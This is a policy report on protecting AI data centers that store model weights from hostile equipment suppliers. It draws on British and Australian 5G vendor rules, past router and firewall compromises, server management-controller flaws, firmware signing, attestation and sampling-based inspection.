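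Ministers had looked for such a combination. According to *Red Zone*, a book on Australia's relations with China, Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull repeatedly pressed the head of the Australian Signals Directorate to find a way to contain the risk. Turnbull would have preferred to keep every vendor available, "but not at the expense of security." The directorate proposed some measures, but the government judged them inadequate.

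The American cybersecurity agency CISA later took a similar view. In *Edge vs. Core* (2020), it warned that core functions were moving into the radio network, making base stations more critical. It did not consider the distinction between core and edge meaningful for managing risk. RUSI disagreed, finding that the two remained technically distinct in 5G. The former Australian official who described the directorate's thinking in The Strategist called the British approach "flawed and outdated."

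Part of this disagreement is about timing, since Australia was describing how 5G would eventually work and RUSI was describing how it worked in 2020. Britain's rules also addressed part of Australia's objection. The NCSC excluded vendors by function rather than by location, so a core function that moved to a base station site would still be off limits to Huawei. But Huawei's radio equipment might then sit beside it, and the protection would depend on how well the phone company separated the two. CISA was worried about this kind of mixing.

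The two governments also stressed different dangers. The NCSC considered ordinary cyberattacks the most significant risk to British networks, and most attackers do not need Huawei's help. Australia's rule addressed the rarer case of a foreign government giving orders to a supplier. Containment is easier to maintain against an outsider who finds a flaw in a base station than against the supplier that designed it and writes its updates.

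Australia has kept its position, though it now admits complete exclusion may be impossible. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025), a government body, told phone companies that some supply-chain exposure "may be unavoidable" because a few suppliers dominate the market for certain components. It asked them to check whether a vendor was selling another company's technology under its own name. It also said no controls would "completely" remove the risk, a weaker claim than the one from 2018.

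The European Union started closer to the British position. Its 5G toolbox of January 2020 recommended that member states restrict high-risk suppliers in key parts of their networks, but left the decision to each government. Some countries imposed firm restrictions and others did little. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed legislation to make restrictions on high-risk suppliers binding across the EU. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member governments to become law.

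### Could China force Huawei to help?

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 was central to the case against Huawei. Silicon Republic's *Australia bans ZTE and Huawei from supplying 5G equipment* summarized the law as obliging all Chinese organizations and citizens to provide information to intelligence agencies. NCSC said that China could use the law to order Huawei "to act in a way that is harmful to the UK." Its other reasons for treating Huawei as high-risk included the company's large share of the British market, China's record of cyberattacks, Huawei's poor engineering and the American sanctions.

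Huawei has denied that Chinese law could oblige it to install backdoors, but neither Britain nor Australia relied only on the text of the law. The NCSC considers both formal and informal influence over a vendor, and Australia's phrase "extrajudicial directions" refers to orders that bypass the courts. A company that receives such an order may have no practical way to challenge it, regardless of what the law permits.

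This argument is about what a government could do, so a supplier can hardly disprove it by behaving well. *5G and National Security*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, describes these measures as rooted in distrust between governments, not only in doubts about the vendor. It compares Huawei's situation with that of American online services after the 2013 revelations about US National Security Agency surveillance. By the same reasoning, a country that distrusts the United States has grounds to distrust American equipment. The argument gives a government a reason to limit its exposure to a supplier, but it is not evidence that the supplier has done anything wrong.

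Huawei also said it had 30 years of experience in cybersecurity without serious trouble and that it let authorities review its source code. It called the Australian decision "extremely disappointing" for consumers, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Australia of inventing excuses to put up barriers.

Huawei did open its code to inspection, but it got little credit because the inspections produced most of the public evidence of its poor engineering. A rival that never opened its code would not have faced such reports. Huawei's clean record is less reassuring, since a state saving its access for a war would not have used it yet.

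### Does a data center have a core and an edge?

The British rules would transfer unevenly to a site that holds frontier model weights.

| Britain's rule for high-risk vendors | Nearest counterpart in an AI data center | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| None in core functions | Accelerators, host processors, weight storage and the servers that hold encryption keys | Well, because these can hold readable weights or the means to decrypt them |
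| None in management and monitoring | BMCs, the management network and the software that assigns jobs to machines | Well, because these control other machines |
| None in internet gateways | Firewalls and the switches at the edge of the site | Well, because stolen data would probably leave through them |
| At most 35 percent of the access network | Switches and transceivers in the fabric | Poorly, because the machines in a cluster depend on one another |

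A cap on one vendor's share of the equipment makes sense in a phone network because each base station serves one area. If every Huawei base station failed, most of the country would still have service. But in a training run, the failure of a small share of the links between accelerators can stop the whole job. A cap also does little to prevent theft, because a site that serves many users runs many copies of the same model, and a third of its machines could easily hold a complete copy.

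The fabric also has no close equivalent in a phone network. It is deep inside the building like a core, but it has as many links and devices as an edge and carries data far more valuable than ordinary phone traffic. Australia's worry about sensitive functions moving outward applies here too, since NVIDIA's network cards run security functions as well as moving data. An operator therefore has to decide what counts as core by what each device can read or control, as the NCSC did, rather than by how close it is to the outside world.

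In other ways a data center is much easier to protect. A phone network must accept connections from millions of strangers' handsets, and many of the serious flaws the British inspectors found were in software that the public could reach. A store of weights does not need to accept connections from the public. The NCSC observed that British phone companies already made flaws harder to exploit by limiting which equipment outsiders could communicate with, and an AI developer can set much stricter limits. Such limits help less at sites that serve users, where some machines must take requests from outside.

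The British advice also contains a precedent for sending secrets through untrusted equipment. The NCSC explained that government networks could keep using public phone networks with Huawei equipment because the government networks were "independently secured and do not trust public networks." An AI developer could likewise encrypt model weights before they reach a suspect switch but, like the phone companies, would still depend on the equipment to keep working.

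Inspection would be simpler for a data center in one respect, because its owner can insist that all its switches, which may number over a thousand, run the same firmware. One software inspection would then cover them all, whereas in 2019 the British center had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four phone companies. Inspectors would still have to check individual switches for tampering.

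It would be harder in another respect, because a data center has many suppliers, and reviewing a single one kept about 40 cleared specialists busy and still gave only limited assurance. Most AI developers also lack a government's authority to demand source code. Huawei accepted the arrangement in a country where it wanted to keep selling, but a maker of optical modules or power controllers may not think one customer is worth the trouble.

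Rules about suppliers' access are easier for data center operators to copy, because an operator can impose them on any supplier, including a trusted one, without first proving that its products are unsafe. Britain advised phone companies to be ready to end, at short notice, the managed services through which Huawei helped run their networks. Australia's 2025 guidance asks companies that outsource equipment management to log everything the contractors do, audit them often and keep the power to cut them off without their consent.

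## Is network equipment from trusted vendors safer?

Limits on a supplier's access make sense for trusted suppliers too, because the best-documented compromises of network equipment involve Western brands, mostly the American makers Cisco and Juniper Networks. This record is the main objection to judging equipment by its maker's nationality. If Chinese spies can get into American routers, an operator who buys only American routers may pay more for little added security.

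Attackers go after whatever equipment their targets own, and American and allied networks contain a lot of Western equipment, so the record does not show that Cisco's routers are easier to break into than Huawei's. The cases do show how intruders get in without the maker's help: they exploit flaws in the product, change the maker's source code, tamper with a shipment or log in with stolen credentials.

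### Known flaws

The largest case is a Chinese espionage campaign that security companies call Salt Typhoon. Agencies from 13 countries signed NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which traces the activity back to at least 2021. The intruders focused on the large routers that carry traffic for phone and internet companies. They targeted more than 200 US companies across 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025).

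The advisory says the intruders had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The flaws it lists were in products from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Ivanti, all American companies. One dated from 2018, and owners could have fixed all of them by installing updates. Investigators had not seen the group use a zero-day, a flaw the maker does not yet know about.

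Once inside a router, the intruders could copy its traffic and change its settings so they could return. They also used trusted links between companies to move from one network to another. A data center with well-maintained routers could still be exposed through its internet provider.

NSA, CISA and FBI call how the intruders first got in during the campaign a "critical information gap," so the list of flaws is probably incomplete. The agencies link the operations to several Chinese companies that sell services to China's army and its Ministry of State Security, and they name three of them.

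Other governments use the same route. In July 2026, a joint advisory warned of a continuing Russian state campaign against vulnerable routers in critical infrastructure (Bosch, 2026, *Russian State-Backed Hackers Target Vulnerable Routers in Critical Infrastructure, Agencies Warn*).

### Altered source code

In December 2015, Juniper announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. These firewalls controlled which traffic could enter a network and also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt data as it crosses the internet.

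Juniper explained little about the changes to its software, so outside researchers worked out their history by comparing dozens of versions. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues found that someone had changed the source code in 2012 in a way that could let them decrypt customers' VPN traffic. A separate change, made before April 2013, gave administrator access to anyone who knew a hidden password. Juniper distributed the first change in its official releases for more than three years.

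The first change was very small because ScreenOS already contained a suspected backdoor. In 2008 Juniper had added an NSA-designed method of generating random numbers. Researchers had warned in 2007 that whoever chose one of the method's values might be able to predict the numbers and break the encryption. The intruders replaced that value with their own. According to a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees cited in Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), the Pentagon had insisted on the NSA method as a condition of some future contracts. The Pentagon declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper, and the NSA would not address allegations about the method.

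Bloomberg also blamed the break-in on APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence. Juniper told Congress only that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" was responsible. The news site CyberScoop noted that the US government had published no assessment of who did it or what data they obtained.

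Even the date of the hidden password is disputed. Bloomberg's sources put it in 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in software that Juniper released in April 2013, which is stronger evidence than anyone's recollection. At the time of Bloomberg's report, no victim other than Juniper was publicly known. That is not very reassuring, since Juniper warned customers that they had no way to tell whether anyone had decrypted their traffic.

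Ordinary checks would have missed the first change. The altered software's output looked as random as before, and an accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS without noticing that one of its safeguards never ran. The British test of whether a product matches its source code would probably have missed the change too, because Juniper was building its releases from the altered code. According to Bloomberg, Juniper had detected the intruders in its network in 2012 and 2014 but took both incidents for ordinary theft of trade secrets.

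Encryption is the main protection for weights that pass through a suspect switch, but in the ScreenOS case someone had altered the device that did the encryption. An AI developer who encrypts weights with a trusted vendor's firewall or network card relies on that vendor to know what is in its own code.

### Tampering in transit

The public evidence of interception comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) describes an internal NSA newsletter from June 2010, published with a photograph of staff working on a Cisco shipment. According to the newsletter, the agency intercepted routers and servers on their way to surveillance targets, installed implants, resealed the boxes and sent them on. One implant contacted the agency after several months and let it explore the customer's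 network, according to a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *NSA intercepts US-made Routers to implant surveillance backdoor*.

This evidence is unusually good because the people doing the tampering described it themselves, but it includes few details. Cisco reviewed the allegations and concluded that they did not identify specific Cisco products, explain how the interception or implants worked, or reveal any new flaws.

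Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama about the NSA intercepting its equipment. Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015) reports that the company also began shipping some equipment to decoy addresses to make a target's order harder for the NSA to identify. An AI developer could take the same precaution, though a delivery of thousands of accelerators is hard to disguise.

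### Stolen credentials

In mid-2024 Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found custom backdoors on Juniper routers. It attributed them to UNC3886, a Chinese espionage group that seemed to focus on defense, technology and telecom organizations in the United States and Asia. Juniper opened its own investigation that July, according to MITRE, a research organization that catalogs attacks.

The Record's *China continues cyberattacks on routers, this time targeting Juniper Networks devices* reports that the group had six versions of its malware, all on old routers that Juniper no longer supported. Mandiant saw no technical overlap between the group and Salt Typhoon.

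The intruders logged in with legitimate credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *Mandiant Uncovers Custom Backdoors on End-of-Life Juniper Routers*. They also got around a built-in check meant to protect the router's files from alteration. A data center should therefore not assume that a compromised device will report tampering correctly.

In 2026 a China-linked group called Fire Ant compromised Cisco routers and the servers that check administrators' logins, then captured traffic, collected passwords and suppressed the records that defenders rely on, according to The Hacker News' *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials* (2026). TechRadar's *Cisco routers are being turned into surveillance vantage points* reports that the group also targeted computers used to manage other machines. An attacker who controls a login server may be able to enter every device that relies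 on it, even though the server itself never handles model weights.

### Would excluding high-risk vendors have helped?

A ban on high-risk vendors would not have prevented any of the main cases. The altered ScreenOS code and the flaws listed as exploited by Salt Typhoon were in American products, and UNC3886 had valid logins to American routers. The NSA chose which shipments to intercept by their destination, so a ban on Chinese brands would not have protected equipment opened in transit.

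Prompt updates would have done more against Salt Typhoon, and replacing old routers would have done more against UNC3886. Inspecting equipment on delivery might have caught some of the NSA's implants. The altered code in ScreenOS was harder to defend against because customers who installed every update received it along with the fixes.

The objection holds for these attackers, but they were all outsiders who first had to gain access. A hostile supplier starts with much of what they had to obtain.

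| Route | What the outsider needed | What a hostile supplier already has |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the product | A flaw that the owner had not fixed | Control over which flaws to leave in, and knowledge of them before anyone else |
| Altered source code | A break-in at the maker that went unrecognized for years | Its own programmers |
| Tampering in transit | Knowledge of the order and time alone with the box | Possession of the product until it ships |
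| Stolen credentials | A valid login | Possibly a maintenance login, if the contract provides one |

A supplier's remote access to its devices can be used to attack its customers. In 2026, attackers broke into GoodCloud, the router maker GL.iNet's service for managing its devices remotely, and used it to install malware on customers' routers and KVMs, which are devices for operating a computer from a distance (Zorz, 2026, *GL.iNet cloud compromise hits routers and KVMs, older backdoors also found*). A supplier acting on a government's orders could send malware as a routine update without having to break in.

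A supplier could also leave a flaw that looks like a mistake, and it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is deliberate. Britain's inspectors found many flaws in Huawei's software but did not attribute them to the Chinese state. In Juniper's ScreenOS, Checkoway and colleagues considered the changes made in 2008 more important than the later tampering, because several of them together made the decryption possible. As far as the researchers knew, Juniper's own engineers had made those changes. Even after a full study, they could not say how the design came about, and Juniper declined to explain.

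Excluding an adversary's equipment therefore protects against an attacker that is hard to stop with updates and password controls. It does not reduce the risk from other attackers, who are the bigger problem for an ordinary company. A developer preparing for the most capable states has to deal with both kinds of attacker, so it still has to maintain equipment from American vendors.

### Evidence of backdoors in Chinese equipment

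There is firm public evidence of a hidden remote-control program in equipment from at least one Chinese maker, though the company sells cheap routers and not data center switches. *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up* (Baines, August 2026) reported the program in 20 router models from Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics, or ZBT. Baines's employer, the security firm VulnCheck, bought one of the routers and took control of it through the program.

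VulnCheck considered the program intentional. ZBT's own software started the program whenever the router was switched on, and the program's name imitated a normal part of the operating system. VulnCheck published its findings without first giving ZBT time to prepare a fix, reasoning that such notice is meant for makers who have made a mistake.

Later that month, Baines's *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* described two more implants in an $88 router that ZBT had built and a small New York company sold under its own brand. One of the implants could collect the owner's internet account details and redirect traffic.

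ZBT denied malicious intent. It called the first program an "after-sales technical support tool" that it used only when customers asked, and said no one had used it for unauthorized access. Baines found no way for a customer to request or authorize that access, and argued that ZBT could not know who had used the implants because they were so poorly protected that strangers could take them over. TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors* reports that ZBT withdrew the affected firmware and promised fixes.

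There is strong evidence that ZBT shipped routers with hidden remote access, but much weaker evidence about who it was for. VulnCheck counted 203 devices in 22 countries that responded to a test for one implant, but The Hacker News' *China-Made ZBT Routers Ship With Two Implants Giving Unauthenticated Attackers Root Access* (2026) notes that this is a count of reachable devices, not compromised ones. VulnCheck also took over an abandoned internet address that some of the routers were programmed to contact. Of the 392 devices that contacted it, 390 were in China, most of them on China Mobile's network.

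Baines concluded that the second implant was technology for domestic surveillance. Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* also describes the surveillance as apparently aimed at the Chinese market. That is plausible, but the 392 devices are an unrepresentative sample, because routers set up to contact ZBT's main server would not appear in it. VulnCheck's reports do not identify a government order behind the implants or a foreign victim.

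Firmware seems to matter more than where the hardware was built. MOFI Network, a Canadian company, sold a router based on ZBT's hardware but wrote its own firmware, and VulnCheck found no implants in the version it examined. A rule that covers only new products would miss much of the problem. US regulators banned new foreign-made routers in the spring of 2026, but *Maybe the FCC was onto something* (Schenck, 2026) notes that the ZBT models predated the ban and stayed on sale.

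The ZBT case is weak evidence about Huawei or Innolight. Both have much more public reputation to lose than ZBT, since ZBT mostly makes routers for other companies to sell. The British reports on Huawei also describe no implants.

The concern about optical transceivers remains hypothetical. The Reuters report on the planned US ban, published in Gulf Times as *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026), cites no module that has caused harm. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk." He argued that, with so many data centers under construction, it is better to secure the supply chain from the start than to replace the modules later.

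## Why do firmware and management systems matter so much?

Nearly every server has a remote-control system that its maker openly advertises, unlike the one ZBT hid in its routers. The administrators of a large data center cannot walk over to each machine that freezes, so server makers add a baseboard management controller (BMC), which has its own firmware, operating system and network address. Outsiders have good reason to break into the BMC, and a supplier that controls its firmware can get into the server without adding hidden hardware.

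### What a BMC can do

An administrator can use a BMC to restart a server, install updates, reinstall the operating system and monitor the hardware, according to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026). TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* also lists a remote console, which lets the administrator see and operate the server as if sitting in front of it.

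Although none of these functions reads model weights directly, someone who can reinstall the operating system can choose the software that handles the weights when the next job loads. That software could read the weights if the host processor decrypts them. If only the accelerators have the key, the attacker could still stop the job or change its settings.

An implant in a server's baseboard management controller (BMC), like other firmware implants, can evade the server's security software and survive a reinstall of the operating system. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described a disk-wiping implant in the BMC firmware of HPE servers. The implant also blocked firmware updates while making the BMC report that they had succeeded.

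Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, called BMC firmware "highly privileged" and said organizations frequently neglect to defend it. According to CISA (2023), organizations often neglect strong credentials, firmware updates and network separation for BMCs.

### Two clusters with one management network

Suppose a developer runs two clusters in one building. Cluster A trains an unreleased model on equipment from trusted suppliers. Cluster B serves an older model and includes adversary-supplied switches and power equipment. No cable connects their data networks, so nothing in B can read or alter the data traffic in A. But to save money, the developer manages both clusters through one network and with the same administrator accounts.

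An attacker who controls a device on B's side of the management network may now be able to reach the BMCs in A. If the attacker also has an administrator's password from B, which works in A too, they could restart or reinstall A's servers even though the data networks are still separate.

Researchers at Lava, a data center security company, found that stolen logins often work on several management interfaces at the same site, according to Techzine. They said a single compromised BMC could be a "springboard" to the wider management environment.

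The developer could fix part of the problem and still leave a route between the clusters:

| Management arrangement | What someone who has compromised B could reach in A |
|---|---|
| One network, one set of credentials | A's BMCs, with a login that works |
| One network, separate credentials | A's BMCs, but without a valid login, so the attacker would need a flaw that bypasses it |
| Separate networks, one login server | The server that decides who may enter A |
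| Separate networks, login servers and credentials | Nothing directly, though shared staff, laptops and firmware updates could still connect the clusters |

NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) discusses a single site whose management network shares login, logging or other services with the network that carries ordinary work, and warns about the login server in particular. An intruder who takes over a shared service can use it to cross from one network to the other. The same reasoning applies to two clusters that share services.

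The safest design in the NSA guidance gives every device a dedicated management port on a physically separate network, and gives administrators workstations that connect only to that network. This requires buying and maintaining extra switches, cables and servers. Separating the networks virtually costs less, and some of NVIDIA's reference designs do this, but the NSA considers it less secure. The agency also advises operators to check their logs for unauthorized logins and reboots. In the example, an unexplained restart in A might be the first visible sign of trouble in B.

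### Flaws in AMI and Supermicro controllers

BMC software often comes from a company whose name does not appear on the server. AMI, an American firm, supplies MegaRAC to many server makers, so one mistake in it can affect several brands. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* describes two serious MegaRAC flaws from 2023 that researchers thought could expose millions of devices.

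In March 2025 the same researchers, from the security firm Eclypsium, disclosed another vulnerability. It let someone who could reach a MegaRAC controller over the network take control of it without a valid login. AMI gave it the maximum severity score of 10, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. The products confirmed to be affected included servers from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack. One of the HPE models holds eight NVIDIA GPUs. AMI sent a fix to the server makers, and each had to build it into its own update before operators could install it.

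On June 25, 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists July 16 as the deadline to apply the fix or stop using the product. The listing shows that attackers exploit BMCs, but CISA's alert identified no attacker or victim, so it doesn't show that anyone has reached an AI developer this way.

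Researchers at the firmware security company Binarly found ways around a different safeguard in servers from Supermicro, a large American manufacturer. Before a Supermicro BMC installs new firmware, it checks a digital signature that should prove the firmware came from Supermicro. The researchers could make this check accept altered firmware.

Repairing the check took three attempts. Supermicro released the first fix in January 2025. In September, Ivanov (2025) reported in *Broken Trust* that Binarly had bypassed it and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. These two flaws have severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4, both medium (The Hacker News, 2025). Binarly then bypassed the September fixes as well. In January 2026, Supermicro released another set of fixes for two flaws rated 7.2, or high (Thomas-Krenn, *Supermicro BMC safety instructions January 2026*).

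An attacker would need administrator access to the BMC or would have to trick an administrator into installing the altered firmware. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the altered firmware would give the attacker complete control of the BMC and access to the server's operating system, and it would survive a restart. CISA had recorded no exploitation of one of the flaws when it assessed that flaw in September 2025, according to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* shows the same for one of the later flaws in January 2026.

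These scores are lower than AMI's partly because the attacker must already have more access. The lower scores make sense for an outsider but understate the danger from a supplier or maintenance contractor who already has an administrator's login. The signature check is supposed to limit what such a person can do.

Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concluded that the January fixes worked on the two motherboards Binarly examined, the X12STW-F and X13SEM-F. Binarly still had reservations, because Supermicro had not replaced the keys it uses to sign firmware and because the new check on the X13SEM-F ran in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of its more protected area. On that board, the altered firmware had run even with the root of trust switched on, so an operator who saw "root of trust" on the specification sheet would have had less protection than the term implies.

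### More flaws in 2026

Three scans in the summer of 2026 found many poorly protected BMCs. In July, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reported that Lava had found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet that still offered IPMI, a 22-year-old management protocol. About two-thirds of them disclosed scrambled passwords because of a weakness first published in 2013. Lava's testers got into some BMCs within minutes by guessing basic passwords. SecurityBrief reported that Supermicro told Lava it would evaluate stronger default passwords.

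In August, HD Moore, the head of the security company runZero, announced more than a dozen new BMC flaws. His scan found over 86,000 BMCs with management services open to the internet, and 54 percent had at least one critical flaw. Another scan covered 126,761 BMCs inside corporate networks and found at least one critical flaw in nearly 29 percent. The internal figure is more relevant to AI developers, who should never connect the BMCs of servers that store model weights to the internet. But AI developers may maintain their servers better than the average company, so the figure is not an estimate of their security.

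The new flaws affect equipment from makers in several countries, including the American firms Dell, HPE and Supermicro, the Chinese firms Huawei, H3C and Lenovo, and Japan's Fujitsu (runZero, *Lights Out BMC Research*; TechSpot). Some NVIDIA systems are also affected because their BMC software derives from OpenBMC, an open-source project. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical OpenBMC flaws in September, including one that lets an attacker bypass the login. An attacker must log in to exploit many of the flaws, but TechRadar notes that some smaller ones require no login.

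The usual advice is to isolate BMCs that still lack a fix. This would have stopped most of the attacks that start on the internet, but it leaves the flaws in place. After earlier flaws in its BMCs, Supermicro told customers that a private network would "reduce, but not eliminate" their exposure. runZero also warns that the new flaws may let attackers get around the separation between networks.

NVIDIA's security team examined a BMC firmware package that is common in data centers, found 18 flaws and built nine working attacks to measure their effect. The team did this without the source code, so a buyer with enough skill can test a supplier's firmware without the supplier's help, though few buyers have a team like NVIDIA's.

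Firmware also matters outside the BMC. In October 2026, researchers disclosed a critical flaw in UEFI, the firmware that starts a server's main processor and loads the operating system. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), gave its severity as 9.5 out of 10 and reported that most server vendors use the affected code. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reported that an exploit was already circulating.

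### Did China plant chips on Supermicro boards?

The most famous claim about hostile server hardware also involves the BMC, and nobody has proved it. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* reported that Chinese operatives had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to Supermicro motherboards. The chips supposedly worked through the BMC and reached almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple. Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed sources.

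Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied the story. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Amazon and Apple. Supermicro hired an outside investigations firm, which tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware.

Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with *The Long Hack*, which described years of US government investigations and added claims about altered firmware. Supermicro rejected that story too and said the government had never contacted it about any such investigation.

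In 2019 the researcher Monta Elkins showed that such an attack is technically possible by using a small added chip to take over a Cisco firewall. But if the 2018 story were true, many implanted chips would have reached companies with the skill to find them. Eight years later nobody has publicly produced one, so the claim of a wide campaign looks doubtful. It is harder to rule out a few altered boards that investigators kept secret. The firmware flaws are a better reason for caution, because researchers have demonstrated them, Supermicro has confirmed them, and they affect the same controller.

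### Signed firmware and roots of trust

The main American guide to protecting firmware is SP 800-193, which the standards agency NIST published in 2018. It divides the work into protection, detection and recovery.

A protected device installs only firmware with a valid signature. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the firmware file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If someone changes the file after the maker signs it, the device should reject it. The Supermicro flaws allowed altered firmware to pass this check.

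Detection means that the device checks its firmware again at startup, in case someone has changed it by another route. Recovery means that the device can restore a good copy from storage that an attacker cannot alter. Recovery is especially important for an AI developer, because an attacker who corrupted the firmware of a whole cluster could otherwise leave technicians to repair thousands of servers by hand.

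All of this depends on the chip's root of trust. Makers of server chips have traditionally used private designs for it, which customers cannot examine. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into processors, accelerators and other data center chips. Anyone can check its design for mistakes, but a buyer still has to trust that the factory built the published design and added nothing to it.

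The draft SL5 standard requires accelerators that hold weights to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, even when an attacker fully controls the host. Thiergart and colleagues reason that firmware runs all the chip's other defenses, so whoever changes it can switch those defenses off. For other components, including BMCs, the draft mostly defers to existing government frameworks, so operators have less specific guidance for the controllers that have caused most of the problems described here.

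### How attestation works

A device that checks its own firmware may still be lying about the result, as the implant in HPE's servers did. Attestation lets another machine check the device from outside:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the device starts, its root of trust computes the hash of the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware does the same for the next piece, and so on. The chip stores these hashes, called measurements, where later software cannot erase them.
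3. A separate machine, the verifier, sends the device a new random number.
4. The device signs the measurements and the random number with its secret key and sends them back.
5. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature. The random number shows that the reply is new and not a recording from a time when the device was clean.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved firmware. If they match, it can admit the device to the network or release the key that decrypts the weights.

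The check is automatic, so an operator can run it often on every device that supports it. Thiergart and colleagues ask for continuous attestation of accelerators, with logs that would reveal any attempt to alter them. A match does not prove the device is safe at that moment, because an attacker may have exploited a flaw in the approved firmware after it started.

### When the adversary signs the firmware

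Attestation can show that a device is running approved firmware, but not that the firmware is harmless. If a government orders a switch maker to add a hidden function to its next official release, the maker can sign the release as usual, the switches will accept it, and their measurements will match the values the maker published. Every switch running that release will pass attestation despite containing the hidden function.

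The maker might also have copied the secret keys at the factory, which would let it fake the proof. The measurements cover firmware and not the physical chip, so they might miss a hidden circuit. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses all other security mechanisms.

A manufacturer can distribute compromised firmware without intending to. Juniper's official ScreenOS releases contained altered code for years, and checking a signature would not have exposed the alteration, because the code did come from Juniper.

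Signature checks can make a hostile supplier harder to defend against. MOFI, the Canadian company that sold ZBT's hardware, avoided the implants by writing its own firmware. A customer cannot do that if the device accepts only firmware signed by the original maker.

Caliptra can require updates to be signed by both the device's maker and its owner. The maker then cannot install an update alone, and the owner can stay on one version while reviewing the next. This is only a partial remedy because someone still has to review the updates, and Britain's inspectors spent years doing that work for Huawei alone.

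An operator can also add a root of trust from a different company. Microsoft's Project Cerberus, for example, uses a separate chip to check and guard the firmware of other components, so the operator would not have to rely on a suspect BMC to verify its own firmware. This protects well against secret changes made after the operator has approved a version, but it cannot find a hidden function that was already in that version.

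### Inspection and sampling

Attestation cannot reveal extra hardware, so operators also have to examine the equipment itself. For this, the SL5 draft relies on SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain security. Following that guide, Thiergart and colleagues say operators should physically inspect critical parts before first use and periodically afterward. They mention X-ray-type imaging, materials analysis and electrical tests. They also want operators to confirm where components came from and examine how the supplier configured them.

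For accelerators, the draft adds an acceptance test, which the operator runs on a sample before accepting the delivery. The testers confirm that the host cannot read the accelerator's protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would catch a feature that does not work as promised, but probably not a working feature that also does something else.

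How much a sample can reveal depends on how many units someone has altered. If a delivery of $N$ devices contains $k$ altered ones, a random sample of $n$ devices includes at least one of them with probability

$$1 - \binom{N-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

For the 1,040 switches in NVIDIA's largest listed cluster, the chances are:

| Altered switches | Chance that a sample of 50 includes one | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one |
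|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 29% |
| 10 | 39% | 97% |
| 104 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Sampling therefore works poorly against an agency that intercepts a shipment and alters one switch. The operator would have to inspect 988 of the 1,040 switches to have a 95 percent chance of including the altered one. Some inspections also destroy the device, so the operator can't use them on every switch.

If the maker has put an implant in every unit, even a sample of one will contain it. But inspectors would find it hard to recognize, because they have no clean unit to compare it with and the implant may look like an ordinary part of the design. The percentages in the table assume that inspectors never miss an implant in a unit they inspect, so they are upper limits.

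An operator can improve the odds of finding a compromised unit by selecting some units for inspection based on risk. Under the NIST control on inspection, which the draft adopts, a change in packaging, specifications, factory or seller is a reason to look more closely. Inspectors can also concentrate on equipment that controls other machines. A cluster has far fewer management switches and login servers than accelerators, so an operator may be able to examine every one of those switches and servers.

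An acceptance test provides little assurance about firmware that arrives a year later. The draft therefore includes a control that requires another assessment before any modification or update. This conflicts with the advice to install fixes quickly, which would have protected owners of AMI-based servers. For each update, an operator who distrusts the supplier has to decide whether running with a known flaw for a few weeks is more dangerous than installing unexamined code. Keeping the device on an isolated management network during the review reduces the risk of waiting.

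## Can weights leak through side channels?

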